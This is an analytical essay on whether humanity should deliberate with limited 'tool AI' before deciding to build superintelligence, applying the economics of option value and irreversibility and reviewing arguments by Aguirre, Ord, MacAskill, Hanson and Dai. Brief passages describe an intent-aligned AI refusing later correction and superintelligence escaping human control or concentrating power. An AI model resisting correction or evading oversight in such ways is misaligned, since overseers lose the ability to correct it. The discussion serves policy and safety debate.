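# Deliberating before building superintelligence: option value and irreversibility

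## The choice and how to value keeping it open

Superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than the best humans in essentially every field. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether to build it and when to decide. Some want humanity to first work out what future it wants, using only limited AI, and then decide whether to build superintelligence at all. Others want to first build advanced AI that does what its operators intend, and then deliberate with its help. Part of the disagreement is about AI, but much of it is about how to value delaying an irreversible step, a general problem that economists have studied since the 1970s, mostly with forests and factories in mind.

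### The vocabulary

Tool AI is AI that people use and control for set purposes, and that does not combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman ability. The physicist Anthony Aguirre defines it this way in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Keep The Future Human, a longer essay against building superintelligence. Aguirre describes three overlapping circles for autonomy (the system acts by itself), generality (it can do many kinds of task) and intelligence (it does them very well). Systems inside only one circle are the least risky. An auction bidding bot has mainly autonomy, a small language model mainly generality, and AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, mainly intelligence. Systems inside two circles are more useful and riskier. Full artificial general intelligence and superintelligence fall inside all three, and Aguirre does not want them built.

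So a "tool" can be powerful. A general system that only answers questions can count, and so can a combination of several AI components and ordinary software, provided people can monitor how the parts work together. A tool can also be dangerous, and Aguirre likens it to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger. The definition also sets a demanding condition on control, requiring people to stay closely involved in what the system does and to make the important decisions themselves. Where a system does act alone, its makers must provide a guarantee, which for Aguirre means a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it.

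An AI is intent-aligned when it tries to do what its operators want, even if what they want is bad. For example, the intent-aligned AI of a dictator who wants to stay in power tries to keep him there. An AI is corrigible when it lets its operators correct it, change its goals or shut it down. Intent-aligned AIs are usually corrigible, because operators usually want to be able to correct their machines. But operators who distrust their future selves could order an AI to ignore any later change of mind, and an AI that obeyed would be following their intent while refusing correction. Corrigibility also covers only the operators' control over the AI itself. Switching off an AI does not undo what it has already done to the economy or the balance of power, so a corrigible AI can still leave society in lock-in, a state in which some feature of society, such as its values or its rulers, can no longer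 change in practice.

Under the long reflection, a proposal by the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then spend a long time working out what is of value, and only then take irreversible steps such as settling the universe. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Long reflection* gives Ord's figure for its length as centuries or more, while MacAskill has suggested perhaps a million years. Ord has said that this reflection should come before superintelligence. The entry also describes an objection, which it traces to Felix Stocker and the economist Robin Hanson, that removing nearly all catastrophic risk would itself require large irreversible decisions about global government, space and the enhancement of human minds, which the reflection was supposed to inform. If so, humanity could not make itself safe without making irreversible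 commitments before the reflection began.

### Two orders

The tools-first order is to deliberate using only tool AI, then decide whether to build superintelligence, with the option of never building it still open. The build-first order is to build intent-aligned advanced AI, then use its help to deliberate about everything else.

People who follow the build-first order can still debate ethics, politics and the settlement of space, with far better help than anyone has now. But there is little point in their debating whether to have advanced AI, because they already have it. Supporters of the tools-first order consider this the largest decision of all and object to making it before deliberation starts. Their opponents reply that people need aligned AI to deliberate well, or that waiting also closes off some possible futures. MacAskill has proposed a different target called viatopia, a state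 of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be.

The tools-first order seems to have an advantage, because a society that waits can still build superintelligence later, while one that has built it may be unable to go back. Aguirre calls this an asymmetry. If some great benefit does require superintelligence, humanity can wait until it knows how to get the benefit safely, and almost everyone will still enjoy it, whereas rushing could end in disaster for all. Aguirre accepts that cures for diseases would come later, so some people would miss them. The argument is persuasive but not quantitative, and it leaves open how much delay the asymmetry justifies and what would have to be true for it to fail. The economics of irreversible decisions is useful for both questions.

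### Option value, from forests to factories

Suppose a government must decide whether to clear a forest for farmland. It knows roughly what the crops would be worth, but not what the forest is worth, because nobody has studied most of the species in it. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares the value of the crops with the average of the forest's possible values. If the crops are worth more than that average, the government clears the land.

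This procedure treats today's decision as the only one, so it leaves out the value of learning more before deciding. If the government waits, biologists may find out what the forest is worth, and the government can then keep it if it is precious and clear it if it is not. That discovery is useless if the government has already cleared the forest. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can lower the net benefit of an activity, and that efficient policy will then generally restrict it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result from the case of a ring road around Paris that would run through public forests. He found that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often. Neither result depends on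 a dislike of risk, so even a planner who cares only about average outcomes should wait more often than the simple calculation implies.

Economists call the missing amount quasi-option value. It is a kind of option value, the extra worth of a course of action that leaves a later, better-informed choice open. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe it as a shadow tax on development. A planner who forgets that information is coming can still make the right decision by subtracting the tax from the value of developing now. They also stress that Arrow and Fisher never held that irreversible acts are forbidden. Irreversibility lowers the benefits of acting, and the planner then weighs the remaining benefits against the costs as usual.

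The result holds only if there is uncertainty, a step that nobody can reverse, and a prospect of learning. The prospect of learning is the easiest condition to forget. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, points out that delay gains nothing if further information cannot remedy the ignorance. So if a society expects to understand superintelligence no better in fifty years, option value gives it no reason to wait that long.

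Business economists reached a related idea in a different way. A firm can't recover most of what it spends on a new plant, but it can usually choose when to spend. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990), a working paper by the economist Robert Pindyck, starts from those two facts. Dixit and Pindyck developed the theory in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*, which treats the chance to invest as something like a financial option, a right to buy that its holder need not use. A firm that invests uses up the option and gives up the chance to wait for better information. Dixit and Pindyck count that loss as part of the cost of the investment, so a project that only just covers its other costs is a bad one.

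The evidence on how large these values are in practice is thin and mixed. The OECD chapter reports a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered much less than getting the ordinary values right. It also reports a survey about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, with only 158 respondents, in which the price people put on giving up a year of learning was more than 75% of what they would pay for the clean-up. Neither result transfers to superintelligence, but the Costa Rican study is a useful warning against spending a lot of effort on the value of keeping a choice open when the outcome depends mostly on how good or bad the thing itself would be.

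Economists also disagree about how far the 1974 results extend. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, explain that the results cover all-or-nothing choices, or choices whose benefits rise linearly. For choices of degree, several later economists derived conditions under which better prospects of learning might justify more commitment now. Narain and colleagues reply that these conditions are stricter than the result needs and that the real exceptions are rare. Whether to build superintelligence is an all-or-nothing choice, so the classic result applies to it. It is less settled whether the result applies to choices of degree, such as how capable a system to allow this decade.

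### Two different values of waiting

Environmental economists and business economists both wrote about the option value of waiting, but for years it was unclear that they meant different things by it. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, separates the two meanings with a two-period model. In the first period, a decision maker either acts irreversibly or waits. The decision maker learns the truth between the periods and, after waiting, can still act in the second.

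Traeger compares three decision makers of increasing sophistication. The first thinks the choice is now or never. The second knows that it can be postponed but does not expect to learn anything by waiting. The third knows both that it can be postponed and that more information will arrive. Quasi-option value is what waiting is worth to the third decision maker minus what it is worth to the second, which is the value of learning, given that one waits. The Dixit-Pindyck value is the best one can do when able to wait and learn, minus the best one can do when the choice is now or never. It is the net advantage of waiting, and it is zero when waiting has no advantage.

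An example illustrates the difference, using invented numbers rather than estimates. Suppose that building superintelligence has a 0.6 chance of turning out well, worth +100, and a 0.4 chance of turning out badly, worth −100. Never building is worth 0. Waiting subtracts 10, which represents everything people lose through delay. For now, suppose also that a bad decision to build can't be undone, that society can always still choose after waiting, and that it learns during the wait how building would turn out.

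| Course of action | Calculation | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| Never build | | 0 |
| Build now | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 | 20 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then build | 20 − 10 | 10 |
| Wait, learn the truth, build only if it is good | 0.6 × 100 − 10 | 50 |

The value of learning while waiting, which Traeger calls the quasi-option value, is 50 − 10 = 40. This equals the expected harm that the knowledge prevents, a 0.4 chance of losing 100. The net advantage of waiting over building now, which Traeger calls the Dixit-Pindyck value, is 50 − 20 = 30. The example subtracts the 10 only if society keeps the question open. Traeger's formulas would also subtract it if society refused outright, but both values are the same either way. The shadow tax gives the same net advantage. Subtracting 40 from the 20 that building now is worth leaves −20, which is 30 less than the 10 from waiting in ignorance.

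The value of learning (40) and the net benefit of waiting (30) need to be kept separate because the first can be positive when the second is negative. If the loss from waiting rises from 10 to 45, the value of learning is still 40, since the knowledge would still prevent the same harm. But waiting is now worth 60 − 45 = 15 and building now is worth 20, so society should build. Concluding from the 40 alone that society should wait would repeat an old mistake. Fisher and Hanemann wrote their note to correct the economist A. M. Freeman, who had confused quasi-option value, which is never negative, with the net benefit of preservation, which can be.

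Impatience, like a direct cost of waiting, can make it better to act now. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and pays either 4 or nothing, at even odds, and a decision maker who waits discounts the later gains. Learning always has some value in this example, but waiting is better only if a unit of benefit in the second period is worth more than two-thirds of a unit today.

The best choice also depends on the chance that superintelligence turns out well. If the loss from waiting stays at 10, waiting is best when that chance is between 0.1 and 0.9. Above 0.9, building now is best, because the knowledge gained by waiting would prevent too little harm. Below 0.1, success is so unlikely that finding out is not worth 10, and society should refuse to build. The argument for waiting looks so strong at first because waiting is best across most of the range. But these results depend on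 the three assumptions made just before the table, and people in this debate reject every one of them.

### Letting the assumptions go

The value of keeping the choice open depends on the chance r that humanity can undo a bad decision to build, the chance s that the choice is still open after a period of waiting, and the chance q that people act on what they learn while they wait.

If people build now, there is a 0.4 chance of a bad outcome, which is worth −100. With probability r, they can undo a bad outcome and end up at 0, so building now is worth 20 + 40r. When r = 0, this is 20, as before. When r = 1, it is 60, because people keep the good outcomes and undo all the bad ones.

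Waiting takes a little longer. If the choice survives and people act on what they have learned, they build only in the good case, which is worth 60. If the choice survives and they ignore what they have learned, they build anyway, and that is worth the same 20 + 40r as building now. If the choice does not survive, society gets some other payoff, L. Perhaps a rival has built superintelligence carelessly, or a regime has taken power and closed the question for good. Waiting costs 10 in every case. Altogether:

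Waiting = s[60q + (1 − q)(20 + 40r)] + (1 − s)L − 10

In this example, L is −20, a moderately bad result. If r = 0 and q = 0.5, building is permanent and people heed the evidence half the time. Building now is then worth 20 and waiting is worth 60s − 30, so waiting is better only if s is above about 0.83. If r is instead 0.5 and s is 0.9, with q unchanged, building now is worth 40 and waiting is worth 33. Building now is then better even though the choice has a 90% chance of surviving. As before, these numbers are illustrative and are not estimates.

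Rearranging the formula shows where the 7 points went. The advantage of waiting over building now is

40sq(1 − r) − 10 − (1 − s)(20 + 40r − L)

The first term is the value of learning. It was 40 in the simple example, but it now shrinks with each doubt about whether the choice will survive (s), whether people will act on the knowledge (q) and whether mistakes are permanent (1 − r). The 10 is what society gives up by waiting. The last term is the expected loss from waiting and finding the choice gone. In the case just given, the learning is worth 9, society gives up 10 and the expected loss is 6, so waiting is worse by 7.

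Because s, q and 1 − r are multiplied together, moderate doubts about each combine into a severe doubt about the whole. Even if the choice is certain to survive, waiting is better than building only when q(1 − r) is more than a quarter. The table gives the value that s must exceed for waiting to be better, with L still at −20.

| | q = 1 | q = 0.75 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.83 | a tie at best |
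| r = 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.92 | never |
| r = 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.93 | a tie at best | never |
| r = 0.75 | a tie at best | never | never | never |

The case for the tools-first order is strongest in the top left corner, where building is permanent and people heed evidence. An opponent could weaken the case for waiting by showing that society could reverse a bad decision to build, that some developers would evade a ban on superintelligence, or that nobody changes course because of what philosophers and scientists find out.

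A skeptic could object that the formula is built to make waiting look bad, since the product of several probabilities tends to be small. That is partly fair, and varying L is the best way to test it. If losing the choice only means that someone else builds superintelligence with the same odds of success, L is 20 rather than −20. Then, with r = 0 and q = 0.5, waiting is better whenever s is above 0.5. If losing the choice is as bad as the worst outcome of building, L is −100 and s must exceed 0.93. The result therefore depends heavily on what happens if waiting fails, and people who think a rival would do at least as well as they would have much less to fear from trying to wait.

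The length of the wait also matters, which is a problem for the long reflection. If each year brings a 1% chance of losing the choice, s drops below 0.83 after about 18 years. Ord and MacAskill do ask for safety from catastrophe before the reflection starts. To keep s above 0.83 through a thousand-year reflection, that safety would have to reduce the yearly chance of losing the choice to less than about 1 in 5,500.

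The formula also assumes that undoing a bad decision takes no effort and restores everything, but people might recover only part of what they had lost, which would make r less helpful than it looks. It treats the three chances as independent too, though they probably aren't. Institutions strong enough to hold a worldwide limit on AI for decades might also be good at acting on evidence, which would raise both s and q. Or the limit might create agencies and industries that depend on keeping it, which would raise s and lower q.

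Business strategy researchers have reached a similar list of conditions without the algebra. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a model of how firms adopt AI, Tewari (2026) cites Adner and Levinthal's caution that a sequence of decisions is not automatically an option. The holder needs a credible right to act later, a limit on the losses and a real decision at the end. These conditions correspond fairly well to s, L and q. A country that has paused AI development while its rivals have not lacks a credible right to act later. A pause that will end on a fixed date, whatever anyone discovers, has no real decision at the end.

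### Where the learning comes from

The argument so far has assumed that society learns the truth just by waiting. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning, meaning that the information does not depend on going ahead with the project. In dependent learning, only the project can produce the information. For example, an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil under the seabed off California. Fisher and Hanemann agree that in such cases the prospect of learning strengthens the case for some development rather than the case for waiting.

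They thought such cases were less common in environmental policy than Freeman had suggested, because the important uncertainty is usually about what nature is worth, and biologists can study plants without destroying them. Superintelligence is harder to classify. Questions about what makes a life go well, or who should hold power, seem possible to study with tool AI or no AI. But as with the oil, we may have to build a very capable system to learn whether a particular way of aligning it works. If, as supporters of the build-first order believe, people can answer the deepest ethical questions only with help from advanced AI, then most of the learning is dependent and a tools-only period would produce little of it. A period that teaches nothing has the same effect as setting q = 0 in the formula.

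Even then, the best plan depends on how much we must build to learn. Fisher and Hanemann point out that if a small amount of development yields nearly all the information, it is best to develop a little, then pause to look at the results. Tewari's model includes this option as a pilot, which a firm can choose instead of deploying AI fully or waiting. The pilot beats waiting exactly when the expected value of the capability it builds exceeds its cost. Tewari's firm can always abandon the pilot and lose no more than it spent. Some AI experiments can be stopped with similarly limited losses, but an experiment with a system near superintelligence might not be, and calling it a pilot would then assume the reversibility that is in doubt.

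### When waiting is irreversible too

The forest was an easy case in one respect, because only one of the two choices, clearing it, was irreversible. If the government leaves the forest standing for ten years, it can still clear it afterward. The advice "wait when unsure" was therefore advice to make the reversible choice.

Climate policy broke this pattern. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, so emitting while waiting for better science has permanent effects, but money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered either. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studied the tension between the two. Option value can give a society that expects to learn more sound reasons for opposite policies: emitting less now, in case the damage turns out to be severe and permanent, and investing less in pollution control now, in case the equipment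 turns out to be a waste.

*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) describes an earlier model of Kolstad's in which the simple rule doesn't always hold. When pollution is permanent and controls involve no unrecoverable cost, faster learning means lower initial emissions, as the 1974 papers would predict. When part of the cost of controls is unrecoverable, uncertainty could raise or lower initial emissions, depending on the sizes involved.

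In Pindyck's numerical example, a policy would end the emission of 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year, at an unrecoverable cost of $2 billion. The damage per ton of accumulated pollutant rises and falls unpredictably. By the standard calculation, the policy is worth adopting once the yearly damage reaches $16 a ton. Including the option value of waiting, with a fairly ordinary amount of uncertainty, raises that threshold to $32. Damage is currently $20 a ton, so the policy should be adopted now by the first calculation and delayed by the second. Doubling the volatility raises the threshold to about $60. The threshold is lower if the pollutant breaks down more slowly, because the damage done while waiting lasts longer. In this example uncertainty is a reason to delay a protective measure, so option value does not always favor caution.

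*Option values and the timing of climate policy* gives a general rule that compares two totals. The first is the option value of protecting the climate plus the adjustment costs of having cut emissions too little at first. The second is the option value of not sinking money into controls plus the adjustment costs of having cut too much. The rule favors acting early if the first total is larger, and waiting to see otherwise. Uncertainty alone doesn't settle the choice, because it adds to both totals.

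Superintelligence resembles the climate more than the forest if waiting also causes permanent losses. A rival may build first, a war may destroy the institutions that were deliberating, and people who die during the delay cannot be brought back. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has built models of when to launch superintelligence around such deaths. In the formula above, r measures how far people can undo building and s how far they can undo waiting, and the comparison between the two orders depends on both. Waiting comes out ahead by 30 in the simple example and behind by 7 in the case with r = 0.5, q = 0.5 and s = 0.9, although both assume a 60% chance that superintelligence is good and a 40% chance that it is bad.

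## The case for deliberating first with tools only

Supporters of the tools-first order have made their case in pieces, across books, interviews and comment threads. Put together, the argument has five premises:

1. We do not know whether humanity should ever build superintelligence.
2. A period in which people use only tool AI leaves both answers available.
3. Building advanced AI leaves only one.
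4. Deliberation during the tools-only period can improve the decision.
5. The delay is affordable.

If all five premises hold, humanity should deliberate with tools first and decide about superintelligence afterward. Each premise corresponds to a quantity in the model above: the odds of a good outcome, the chance s that the choice stays open, the chance r that people can undo a mistake, the chance q that they act on what they learn, and the loss of 10 from waiting. Each premise can therefore hold to a greater or lesser degree, and someone who accepts all five only in part can still reject the conclusion. Supporters differ in which premise they rely on most.

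### Ignorance and permanence

*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects 2018 interviews in which MacAskill points out how confidently people used to believe terrible things. Aristotle, for example, was brilliant and cared a great deal about ethics, yet he defended slavery on the grounds that some people could not live well without it. MacAskill infers that we probably hold views our descendants will find just as appalling, so we should gather moral information and keep our options open.

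This argument is about values, while the decision about superintelligence is also partly about engineering. But ignorance about either is enough for the premise, and nobody has to think the odds are even. In the simple example, waiting was best whenever the chance of a good outcome was between 0.1 and 0.9, so the uncertainty matters unless a person is very confident in one direction or the other.

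In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) relies most on the claim that building superintelligence cannot be undone. He describes superintelligence as a second species of intelligence that would eventually replace ours, and that people could not control because they could neither understand nor predict it. He expects trouble even if engineers solve alignment, because the companies or governments that owned such systems could absorb most economic and political power, and rival states might fight to prevent that.

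The claim is harder to defend for advanced AI that is not superintelligent and obeys its operators, since they might switch it off. The writer Michael Dickens has tried to address this problem with a dilemma about whether such an AI would be locked in or corrigible.

### What a delay costs

As the universe expands, galaxies recede beyond the reach of any spacecraft humanity could launch, so a civilization that hopes to settle them can reach slightly fewer each year it waits. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, puts the loss at about one part in five billion a year. At that rate, a thousand-year delay would lose one part in five million, and a million-year delay would lose 0.02%. MacAskill compares humanity to a person choosing a career. For a species that may last billions of years, spending tens of thousands of them deciding what to do is like a person spending a few minutes on that choice.

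Ord's case depends heavily on delay losing us little, and by these figures it would lose us almost nothing. But the figures count only what people lose to the expansion of the universe. If each year of waiting also brought a one-in-a-million chance of losing the whole future, the expected loss from that risk would be 5,000 times the loss from expansion.

This is why Ord's strategy begins with existential security, a state in which the risk of permanently ruining humanity's prospects is low and stays low. *What is existential security*, a commentary on Ord's book, explains that even a small yearly risk, if it never falls, practically guarantees a catastrophe eventually.

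The galaxies also mean little to somebody who is ill now and hoping for a cure. Aguirre grants this, but he thinks people would lose surprisingly little overall, because tool AI can deliver nearly everything they want from AI. He says nuclear physics already has physicists, and AI can help by giving them better tools. In Keep The Future Human he notes that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into the language model GPT-4. He also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thinks models no larger than GPT-4 could power 20 or 30 years of incredible economic growth.

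Neither point is strong evidence. Webb was guessing, and AlphaFold succeeded in a field where biologists had spent decades collecting the data it needed. Still, AlphaFold shows that a superhuman result doesn't always require a general system.

### Aguirre's plan

Aguirre wants governments to bar AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman ability, and to focus on strong tools instead. Governments would track the computation companies use for AI and cap the amount used to train and run any system, enforcing this through the few firms that make specialized chips. Developers of systems that combined all three properties would face strict liability, so they would pay for harm even if they had taken care. Makers of more limited systems would get legal protection. Rules would tighten as systems became riskier, and the most capable systems would need safety guarantees before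 anyone could develop them.

Aguirre suggests an Apollo program for controllable AI instead of the Manhattan Project for AI that some people want the United States to run. It would fund security features on chips, software that engineers can prove secure, and mathematical proofs that an AI has a working off-switch. Public bodies and nonprofits would develop some of the tools, so that a few companies don't end up with all the power.

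Several of the tools Aguirre describes would help people deliberate. AI could trace a claim through the analysis to the raw data, so that people could see what supports it. It could look for a way out of situations where every country would gain from a change but none can risk moving first. It could mediate disputes, or let people "talk to a city" by questioning a system that has processed the views of millions of residents. Aguirre thinks the AI of early 2025 could already do this last kind of work, but he doesn't expect markets to produce the tools by themselves.

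Tool AI could also damage deliberation. Aguirre worries about persuasion tailored to each individual and machines that impersonate people and disrupt public debate. If those uses spread faster than the helpful ones, a tools-only period would leave the public worse at deciding than it is today, and the premise that deliberation improves the decision would fail.

It is also hard to keep AI systems limited to being tools. Aguirre concedes that greatly increasing autonomy, generality or intelligence tends to increase the other two, and that developers might easily make a very general and capable system autonomous. To guard against this, they could train systems to be poor at planning, or build ones that avoid questions about what to do. He thinks tools are "probably" manageable, at least while they stay comparable to the most advanced AI of early 2025. A tools-only period that began now would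 start with considerably more capable systems.

Aguirre talks of closing the gates to superintelligence, but he doesn't insist that they stay closed forever. People might eventually choose to build more powerful and independent systems, which he hopes would resemble wise benefactors. He wants people to build them only once they have the scientific understanding and institutions to do it safely, and only if humanity as a whole decides to.

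### Where Ord puts superintelligence

Ord's *The Precipice* does not state outright whether the long reflection comes before or after superintelligence. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI and philosophy, asked him about this in 2026, in the comments on Dai's post *The Long (Self-)Correction*. Ord replied that he had envisaged it coming before, partly because humanity doesn't have to take the risk of developing superintelligence. He said that in an ideally managed world, people would develop many narrower and safer tools to help them think, such as Wikipedia, theorem provers (programs that find or check mathematical proofs) and the mathematics software Mathematica.

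These examples are modest. People used all of them long before chatbots, and none runs anything by itself. Aguirre's tools are much more powerful, so two people who endorse the tools-first order could disagree widely about which AI to allow.

Ord also gave a rule for ending the delay. People would hold back a potentially catastrophic technology until they were sure the risk was low, found a low-risk version, or became sure they could not avoid the risk. They would then adopt the technologies they judged worth having. The third condition seems to allow the delay to end even if no one has found a way to make the risk low. For example, if a rival were certain to build superintelligence anyway, Ord's rule might let a more careful country build it first.

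Ord thinks that MacAskill had the same order in mind, but the 2018 interviews that MichaelA collects make this doubtful. In one of them, MacAskill describes a society with "vast intelligence compared to what we have now", which might only mean cleverer people. In another, he imagines that engineers have solved the problem of controlling AI and that obedient AIs run the economy. He calls it reckless to tell those AIs to work out what is right and then do it. He would have them do moral philosophy and offer arguments, while people keep the final judgment, at least at first. So he wanted to keep open the question of what is valuable, but he seems to have assumed that the question of whether to build advanced AI was already settled.

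It is also unclear who would do the deliberating. Ord writes that the long reflection would aim for a final answer about the best kind of future or, if people can't agree, the best compromise between the remaining views. In an endnote, he considers a deal in which people with different worldviews divide up the galaxies. *Reading List Preview* (2022), a blog post about these passages, asks who the "we" in them is. Ord compares the long reflection to the Renaissance, but most people alive then took no part in it. People who enjoy reflecting might decide that anyone who disagrees hasn't reflected enough, and then choose for everybody, which would not meet Aguirre's demand for a decision by humanity as a whole.

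### Was Hanson fair?

In the same reply, Ord complains that Hanson attacked a straw man, a ban on every new technology and choice until somebody proves it safe or the reflection is over. Ord says neither he nor MacAskill ever proposed this. They would delay only radical technologies and choices, such as superintelligence or humanity's spread across the galaxy.

Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, accurately summarizes the long reflection as a delay to potentially irreversible projects, but disagrees about what counts as irreversible. In passages reproduced in a forum thread, *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, Hanson argues that ordinary small choices add up, and within a few decades change a society so deeply that going back would cost an enormous amount. For example, nobody decided to arrange cities around the car, but rearranging them now would be extremely expensive.

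Hanson argues that preventing all such change for centuries would require far stronger coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, strong enough to be called "world government". People would also get used to a static world and might come to think it ideal. If ending the arrangement required a strong consensus, a small group could veto ending it, and it might last forever.

Ord is right about the main point. He recommends centuries of reflection before "major irreversible changes to our future", by which he means commitments to one vision of it. He adds in the book that life and progress in most areas would continue. People would not have to finish reflecting before they did anything bold, but they would need enough confidence in the broad direction before each step that could lock in much of the future. None of this would have required anyone to stop the spread of the car. Hanson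 grants that people might manage to slow change in a few areas for a limited time to think about especially important actions, which is close to what Ord proposes apart from the length of time.

It is too harsh to call the static-world reading a straw man, because MacAskill's 2018 description could easily be read that way. He described perhaps ten billion people debating for ten thousand years, and not really doing anything in the meantime about settling the stars or building civilization in a particular way. Larks (2022), in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, quotes a later book in which MacAskill considers international limits on how populous any country may become, so that no culture can conquer the rest. Larks finds it unclear whether the proposal forbids economic growth, but thinks future generations might well read it that way. Larks fears that people who no longer had to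 compete, trade or build would get worse at reasoning, including about ethics.

Ord's clarification also does not answer Hanson's worry about getting stuck. In an endnote to *The Precipice*, Ord suggests making it hard to choose options that would close off many others, for instance by requiring a large supermajority. If building superintelligence is as permanent as supporters of the tools-first order believe, it is that kind of option, and a determined minority could block it indefinitely. Some supporters would be happy with that result, but it means that deliberation could not realistically end in a decision to build.

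Over centuries, the ordinary change that Ord would allow would keep producing results that nobody chose or could easily reverse, and some of them might settle questions that people were still discussing. One commenter in the thread on Hanson's essay wanted to permit any change that people could reverse in principle. A reply pointed out that, with enough money and coordination, people could reverse almost anything except extinction, so the rule would forbid very little. Ord's approach is better because it names particular technologies, and a government can at least tell whether it is restricting superintelligence. But it still means that society may change a great deal while it deliberates.

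### Dai's Long Self-Correction

In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai (2026) also wants to delay superintelligence but thinks the usual names for the delay are misleading. "AI pause" doesn't specify how long to pause or why. The purpose is presumably to make AI safer, but Dai thinks the deeper problem is that humans aren't safe. They are too flawed to build or oversee powerful AI, or to serve as the model for its values. "Long reflection" suggests that people mainly need more time to think, but Dai believes flawed people could still go badly wrong with more time, or even with sincere AI thinking for them.

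Dai therefore proposes a long process of fixing the flaws, which include poor long-range strategy and a failure to notice how poor it is. He thinks the main flaws would be hard to fix even with AI assistance or enhanced human intelligence, and he has no method for fixing them. Humans seem to have made progress on these problems over a very long time, for reasons he finds mysterious. He hopes the progress will continue if society preserves the conditions for it and gives no human or machine the power to derail it permanently, but he says this may not succeed. In another discussion, he writes that a solution seems to need some kind of breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophy works, that is convincing enough for everyone to end up agreeing with it.

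Dai thus relies on a stronger version of the first premise than MacAskill does, namely that we don't know whether to build superintelligence and currently aren't competent to find out. Tools alone won't fix this incompetence, and Dai lists tool AI among the partial solutions that people propose too optimistically.

Under the proposal, people should wait until they are fit to decide, which gives a pause a purpose and, in principle, an end. But that point is hard to recognize. One commenter asked how anyone would know that humans had become safe, and got a suggestion about modeling the stability of societies but no usable test. Another objected that advocates of a pause deliberately leave its purpose open, because people with competing ideas about what comes next all need time. Dai thought this made sense and said the new name was not meant to replace "AI pause" where that fits better.

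Ord endorses the Long Self-Correction alongside his own idea, the long reflection, and treats Dai's list as a guide to what people would have to fix during that reflection. He would add scientific knowledge about what humanity can achieve and the downsides of each route. He isn't fully convinced that humans are bad at philosophy, or even sure what the claim means, and he is optimistic because of about three thousand years of moral progress.

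Ord and Dai disagree about when humanity becomes safe. Ord puts security at the start, comparing it to putting out the current fires and building good fire defenses before settling down to think. Dai believes people can achieve security only when the self-correction is mostly finished, because their own flaws could ruin the process even if they had dealt with every other danger. They might slide into a set of beliefs they can't escape, or become overconfident and stop too early. Either mistake could permanently destroy humanity's potential, so a society that could still make one of them is not yet secure by Ord's own standard.

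Ord concedes that removing all the traps first and reflecting second is a simplification. But he expects the traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. He also doesn't want to set up a formal structure for the reflection, so he worries less that a bad design at the start would doom it.

The disagreement changes what a society should expect from waiting. If Ord is right, an early effort can push s close to 1 and keep it there. Suppose instead, with invented numbers, that the process has a 1% chance of failing in its first year and that this risk halves every fifty years as people improve. The choice then survives only about 48% of the time, which is below every threshold in the previous section's table.

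Dai can still prefer to wait, because he thinks flawed people would build badly. If building now had only a 0.2 chance of turning out well, it would be worth −60. Waiting would be worth about −31, assuming that building is permanent, that people act on what they learn, and that losing the choice means somebody else builds at the same odds. Dai can therefore support deliberating first with tools only as the less dangerous of two gambles, whereas Ord can present it as a fairly safe path.

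The philosopher Lukas Gloor raised a problem that affects both of them. In a 2018 essay that MichaelA excerpts, he objects to the idea that we should mainly prevent extinction and leave the moral questions to wiser descendants. He argues that if modest, thoughtful people end up in control of the future, they will already have avoided most of the bad outcomes. He sees a worse danger in things going wrong by accident, so that such people never get control. Gloor was writing about work on extinction risk, but his point also applies here. A society able to restrain itself for centuries and then follow the best arguments would probably have handled superintelligence better than ours in any case. Option value is therefore least useful to the societies that most need help, though Gloor does not conclude that it is worthless.

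### A ban and a delay

People who want to forbid superintelligence permanently can also accept developing tools first. A commenter on *Wei Dai's Shortform* wants a ban on artificial general intelligence for at least a very long time, and thinks it plausible that building an AI more capable than humans will never be fine. Someone with that view and someone who wants a fifty-year delay disagree about whether superintelligence should eventually be built, but they don't need to settle that to decide what to do now. Both would stop the development of superintelligence, could welcome better medical and scientific tools, and need the restriction to hold.

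Supporters of a permanent ban and supporters of delay might even agree on what kind of world to stop in. A commenter on Dai's post thinks advocates of a pause should describe one concretely. In their example, people in 2031 stop developing more advanced AI but keep applying the models they have, until those models help cure cancer and raise living standards everywhere to those of the American middle class. Supporters of a ban could be content with that world indefinitely, and supporters of delay could deliberate in it.

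Supporters of a permanent ban and supporters of delay would disagree over how to end the restriction. Supporters of a ban have reason to make repeal as difficult as possible, since a future government might be reckless or desperate. But a treaty that nobody can repeal removes the choice about superintelligence, which is the same objection that supporters of the tools-first order make to building it now. Supporters of delay need a real decision at the end, so they must say what would justify going ahead. Aguirre's conditions, scientific understanding and the capacity to govern, are sensible but vague, and an opponent of superintelligence could claim in any year that humanity had not yet met them. A workable treaty would have to specify what evidence would reopen the question and which body would judge it, and the two camps would probably disagree on both.

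## The case for building aligned AI first and reflecting with its help

Supporters of building aligned AI first expect advanced AI to provide most of the evidence that could end a delay for deliberation, and most of the progress on what humanity should do with its future. They think that refusing such AI until the deliberation is over means deliberating without the best help available.

### More thinking in less time

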